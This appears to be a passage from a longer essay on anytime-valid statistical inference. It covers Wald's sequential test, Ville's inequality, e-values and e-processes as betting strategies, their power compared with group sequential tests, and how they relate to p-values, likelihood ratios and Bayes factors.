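In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), Wald proposed calculating the likelihood ratio after every observation. The tester rejects the null hypothesis if the ratio is high enough, accepts it if the ratio is low enough, and otherwise takes another observation. To test a fair coin against θ = 3/4 with both error rates at about 5 per cent, the tester stops at a ratio of 19 or 1/19. This takes a little over 20 tosses on average under either hypothesis, whereas a test with a fixed number of tosses needs about 40. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis* likewise describes a considerable saving in the average number of observations.

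Wald's test has one stopping rule, but if we drop the lower threshold and raise the upper one to 20, the tester can stop at any time and reject if the ratio has reached 20. The 1/k limit on misleading likelihood ratios keeps the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis to at most 1/20. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) identifies this one-sided version of Wald's test as the basic modern anytime-valid test. It also shows that the methods trialists use to change a trial's sample size partway through are formally equivalent to such tests.

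The French mathematician Jean Ville had proved a more general limit in 1939, while studying gambling strategies. Suppose a gambler starts with £1, plays a fair game and never stakes more than they have. Ville's inequality states that the chance of ever reaching £k is at most 1/k, because the gambler can't raise their average outcome above £1 by choosing when to quit. If a gambler who quits at £20 got there more than one time in 20, the average outcome would be above £1.

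In the 1960s Herbert Robbins and Donald Darling used this inequality to build statistical tests, as *The extended Ville's inequality for nonintegrable nonnegative supermartingales* (2023) recounts. Wald's ratio needs one specific alternative, such as θ = 3/4, but Robbins averaged the ratio over many alternatives, much as a gambler might divide a stake among several strategies. If each strategy is fair, the combination is also fair. Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, point out that this average equals a Bayes factor with Robbins's weights as the prior. The limit on false positives holds whether or not anyone believes that prior.

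*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) credits Robbins with moving from Wald's single stopping rule to tests that are valid whenever sampling stops. Some of these tests have "power one", meaning that if the null hypothesis is false, a researcher who keeps sampling is certain to reject it eventually. If it is true, the chance of ever rejecting it is at most 5 per cent.

Robbins extended confidence intervals in the same way. A 95 per cent confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, with at least a 95 per cent chance that they all contain the true value. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence* (2025) notes that this is equivalent to 95 per cent coverage whenever the researcher stops.

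For the sampler who stopped at the 169th observation, the ordinary interval ran from 0 to 0.30 standard deviations. A confidence sequence that uses a normal mixture with variance 1 gives −0.11 to 0.41 at the same point, which is 1.7 times as wide. After a million observations it would be 2.3 times as wide as the ordinary interval. But if the true mean is zero, the confidence sequence has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever excluding zero, however long sampling continues. It therefore avoids Cox and Hinkley's complaint about procedures that mislead us most of the time.

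### Betting against the null hypothesis

Since about 2019 statisticians have developed these ideas into a general theory of e-values. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Chugg and colleagues explain it as the payoff of a £1 bet on the data that returns at most £1 on average under the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, such a bet pays £20 or more at most 5 per cent of the time, so a payoff of £20 is evidence against it.

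The bettor can then put the whole payoff into another ticket, designed using all the results so far. The bettor's capital over time is an e-process, a sequence that gives an e-value whenever sampling stops. By Ville's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α times the original stake is at most α.

To bet on θ = 3/4, the bettor stakes half the current capital on heads before each toss, at even odds. A head multiplies the capital by 1.5 and a tail halves it, the same factors as in the likelihood ratio. After nine heads and three tails, £1 has become 1.5⁹ × 0.5³, or £4.81.

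A bettor with no particular value of θ in mind can divide the £1 evenly among all values. The bettor then stakes nothing on the first toss, a third of the capital on the second toss repeating the first result, and after that a share that depends on how far one side is ahead. This bettor finishes with £1.43.

Neither bettor has £20, so neither rejects the fair coin at the 5 per cent level. Each bettor's capital is the same under the twelve-toss plan and the third-tail plan. That capital, in pounds, is an e-value, and the reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value. The reciprocals for the two bettors are 0.21 and 0.70, while the ordinary p-value is 0.073 under the twelve-toss plan and 0.033 under the third-tail plan.

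Either bettor, checking the capital after every toss, would have seen it pass £20 only if the first eight tosses were all heads, which is true of 4 of the 220 possible orders. If heads and tails continued in the same proportion, the first bettor would have £23 after 24 tosses, when the ordinary p-value would be 0.011. The second would have only £19.70 after 36 tosses.

### One stake or many

A sequence of e-values need not be an e-process. Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, shows how to write an ordinary significance test as an e-value, a bet that pays £20 if the p-value is 0.05 or less and nothing otherwise. If the null hypothesis is true, the average payoff is at most £1 for any sample size fixed in advance. But someone who tests after every observation and stops at the first p-value of 0.05 or less is certain to finish with £20.

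A sampler who tests at every sample size and reports only a significant result in effect buys a new ticket each time and counts only the winner. In an e-process, the bettor has to turn the original £1 into £20 without adding money. Multiplying e-values from separate batches of data follows this rule, as long as each ticket is fair under the null hypothesis, given the earlier data.

Suppose the trial of 50 patients had produced an e-value of 4 and the 30 extra patients an e-value of 6. The researchers could multiply them and report 24, regardless of what the manager would have done after other results. Chugg and colleagues note that this product may differ from the e-value the researchers would have got by designing one bet for all 80 patients. Multiplying assumes that both batches test the same claim. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, warn that this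 is rarely literally true of separate studies, because they differ in their patients and outcome measures.

When the null hypothesis covers many values, the bets must be fair or unfavourable under every one of them. If the null hypothesis is that the coin doesn't favour heads, this means every θ from 0 to 1/2. Chugg and colleagues describe an e-process for such a hypothesis as the smallest capital among many games played at once on the same data, one for each value in the null hypothesis.

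The Bayes factor of 20.7 against this hypothesis does not limit the rate of false positives for a fair coin. An e-process can instead average the likelihood over all values of θ above 1/2 and divide by the likelihood at the best-fitting value in the null hypothesis, which here is 1/2. The result is only 2.7, but it limits the rate of false positives for every θ from 0 to 1/2.

### What the freedom costs

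Anytime-valid tests have less power than a single test at a fixed sample size. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, give the example of 100 normal observations with a true mean of 0.3 standard deviations. The ordinary test detects this effect 91 per cent of the time. A likelihood-ratio test that allows a look after every observation detects it 79 per cent of the time, even if the tester chose exactly the right mean in advance. If the tester has to estimate the mean as the data arrive, the figure is 47 per cent.

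Group sequential tests are a fairer comparison because they also allow early stopping. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated a drug trial with up to 200 patients per group, in which 30 per cent of patients responded to the control and 45 per cent to the drug. Schultzberg and Frånberg, who work at Spotify, simulated tests of two versions of a product with up to 1,000 users per version.

| Simulation | Power of the group sequential test | Power of the anytime-valid test |
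|---|---|---|
| Drug trial, 5 looks | 87% | 69% |
| Drug trial, 20 looks | 86% | 72% |
| Product test | 99.6–99.7% | 94–96% |

Both methods used similar numbers of patients in the drug trials, about 150 per group with five looks at the data and 140 with 20. In other versions of the trial, the gap in power ranged from 2 to 29 percentage points and was largest for small effects. In the product tests, the anytime-valid methods stopped slightly sooner when they detected the effect, after about 400 users per version compared with about 425. These methods detect strong effects quickly but miss more of the marginal ones, because their threshold rises slowly as data accumulate, while the group sequential threshold falls.

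Part of the loss comes from error allowance that goes unused. Ville's inequality is nearly exact when sampling can go on for ever, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), but a real study has to end. In the drug trial with 20 looks, the e-process had a false positive rate of 1.2 per cent, against a limit of 2.5 per cent. In Patra and Jha's simulated studies with 100 looks, an e-value procedure had a rate of 2.2 per cent, against a limit of 5 per cent.

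Power also depends on the size of the bet. In the drug trial, the best strategy was to stake 31 per cent of the capital on the drug for each pair of patients, which gave 72 per cent power. Staking 50 per cent gave 59 per cent power, and staking 10 per cent gave 12 per cent.

Koning and van Meer nevertheless argue that a test can remain valid whenever sampling stops without losing power. Their method starts from an ordinary test with a planned sample size. After each observation, the researcher calculates the probability that this test will end in rejection, assuming that the null hypothesis is true. For example, the twelve-toss test rejects the hypothesis of a fair coin on ten or more heads. After eight heads in the first eight tosses, it will reject if at least two of the last four are heads, which has probability 11/16 for a fair coin. At the twelfth toss the probability becomes 0 or 1,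 so the result and the power are the same as those of the ordinary test.

A researcher who has to stop after those eight heads can't yet reject the null hypothesis, but can use 11/16 as the significance level for a test on new data and keep the overall error rate of the original test. This no longer works once the planned sample size is reached because, in betting terms, the ordinary test stakes everything on the result at that point. A researcher who planned 100 observations and got a p-value of 0.06 has lost the whole stake, so a strict limit on error leaves no way to use further data. A likelihood-ratio bettor usually still has some capital after a near miss and can keep betting. In exchange, the likelihood-ratio test has lower power at the planned sample size.

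Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, use the same predicted probability to stop early. The researcher rejects as soon as it passes a high threshold, set by simulation to keep the total error rate at 5 per cent. In one example the ordinary test had a power of 0.90, their test 0.91 and an e-process 0.44. They estimate that e-process methods often need nearly twice the sample to match an ordinary test, and that theirs needs about 2 per cent more. But the researcher has to choose a maximum sample size in advance, so the method suits a trial with a fixed budget better than a study that might continue indefinitely.

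### Choosing the error level after seeing the data

Neyman wanted the significance level to reflect the consequences of an error, but his guarantee requires the researcher to choose it before seeing the data. Grünwald points out that the consequences may not be known until later. For example, a health authority may plan to vaccinate people over 60 if a trial succeeds, then consider vaccinating everyone over 40 after getting a far stronger result than it needed and learning that the virus is spreading faster than expected.

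A very small p-value seems to justify the more drastic action, but it comes with no guarantee. Suppose the authority can accept an average loss of 1 unit if the vaccine is useless. Acting on a false result costs 20 units for a mild action, 100 for a drastic one and 500 for an extreme one. It seems natural to take the strongest action whose cost, multiplied by the p-value, is at most 1. This means acting mildly when the p-value is 0.05 or less, drastically at 0.01 and in an extreme way at 0.002. If the vaccine is useless, the average loss is

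0.04 × 20 + 0.008 × 100 + 0.002 × 500 = 2.6,

which is more than twice what the authority meant to allow. With more grades of action, the loss can grow without limit.

Grünwald's alternative is to take the strongest action whose possible loss is no greater than the e-value. If the vaccine is useless, the e-value averages at most 1, so the average loss is also at most 1. This holds even if someone draws up the list of actions after seeing the data, as long as the method of calculating the e-value was fixed beforehand. Chugg and colleagues report that the only p-values with this property are reciprocals of e-values.

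The ticket that pays £20 or nothing also satisfies the rule, but it can never justify more than the mild action, however strong the data are. To benefit, a researcher needs an e-value that keeps growing with the evidence. Grünwald cautions that statisticians have not yet developed e-values for many kinds of problems that already have p-values.

### What each school gets

Chugg and colleagues compared e-values with other measures of evidence on 21 criteria, most of them taken from the frequentist, likelihood and Bayesian traditions. These are some of their results:

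| | P-value | Likelihood ratio for two exact hypotheses | Bayes factor with a subjective prior | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits long-run false positives | yes | yes | not in general | yes |
| Unaffected by the reason for stopping | no | yes | yes | yes, for e-processes |
| Obeys the likelihood principle | no | yes | yes | partly, for some |
| Unaffected by the second voltmeter | no | yes | yes | partly, for some |
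| Can count against one hypothesis with no stated rival | yes | no | no | yes |
| Handles hypotheses that cover many values | yes | no | yes | yes |

E-values in general do not satisfy the likelihood principle, because ordinary tests are e-values. Written as a bet, the twelve-toss test pays £51.85 on ten or more heads and nothing on nine. The third-tail test pays £30.57 on nine or more. So the same record of nine heads and three tails pays nothing under the first plan and £30.57 under the second. The bet on θ = 3/4 is a likelihood ratio, so it pays £4.81 under both.

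E-values do satisfy a looser version of the principle, that the evidence is never greater than some likelihood ratio with a member of the null hypothesis in the denominator. If a bet is exactly fair, multiplying each outcome's probability under the null hypothesis by its payoff gives products that add up to 1. These products are the probabilities of a rival hypothesis, and the payoff is the likelihood ratio of the rival to the null. If the bet is worse than fair, the payoff is smaller than the ratio.

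The engineer's broken voltmeter remains a partly open problem for e-processes, because their definition refers to a sequence of measurements and therefore depends on what the meter could have shown. Chugg and colleagues don't know whether the definition can avoid this dependence, except when both hypotheses specify the exact probability of the data.

Frequentists therefore get a limit on the error rate without having to know the sampling plan, and likelihoodists get a measure that doesn't depend on why sampling stopped. Both still have reasons to object. A researcher who planned exactly 12 tosses loses power by using a test that allows for stopping at any time. Mayo holds that the two researchers with 169 observations have different evidence, but an e-process gives both of them the same value. A likelihoodist will accept £4.81 as the strength of the evidence for θ = 3/4 over a fair coin,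 but will see no special meaning in £20, which comes from the error rate.

### Too many bets

Any one problem has many possible e-values. For the coin record, a bet on θ = 0.6 gives 2.6, a bet on θ = 3/4 gives 4.8 and a bet spread evenly over all values of θ gives 1.4. All three are valid, so the strength of the evidence depends partly on how the analyst chose to bet.

Chugg and colleagues reply that analysts also choose among p-values and among priors. They concede that p-values are in a somewhat better position, because frequentists broadly agree that the best test is the one with the most power. The most popular standard for e-values is how fast the capital grows on average when the alternative is true. There is less agreement about this standard, and it leads to different bets when the alternative covers many values.

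The analyst must also choose the bet before seeing the data. The bet on θ = 3/4 happens to match the observed proportion of heads exactly, so a reader may wonder whether the analyst picked it afterwards. If the coin is fair, an analyst who always picked the best-fitting θ after 12 tosses would report an average of about 5, far above the permitted 1. Someone who doesn't trust the analyst about the stopping rule therefore has to trust them about the bet, or look for a plan published in advance.

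Another objection is that a large e-value can be strong evidence against one hypothesis without making its rival believable. Chugg and colleagues describe a test of random number generators that uses the file-compression program zip. Random bits are almost impossible to compress, so if zip shortens a string by ten bits, the e-value against randomness is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is strong evidence that the bits are not random. The formal rival hypothesis consists of the probabilities implied by the lengths of zip's files, but nobody thinks it describes how the generator works.

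This is an advantage for critics like Barnard and Cox, who wanted to ask whether data agree with a single hypothesis. But the result has no clear meaning for likelihoodists, who think evidence always compares two hypotheses.

A small e-value isn't necessarily evidence for the null hypothesis either. Someone who bet on θ = 1/4 would have less than a penny left after nine heads and three tails, because they bet on tails being more likely. A bettor who stakes nothing finishes with £1 however the coin lands.
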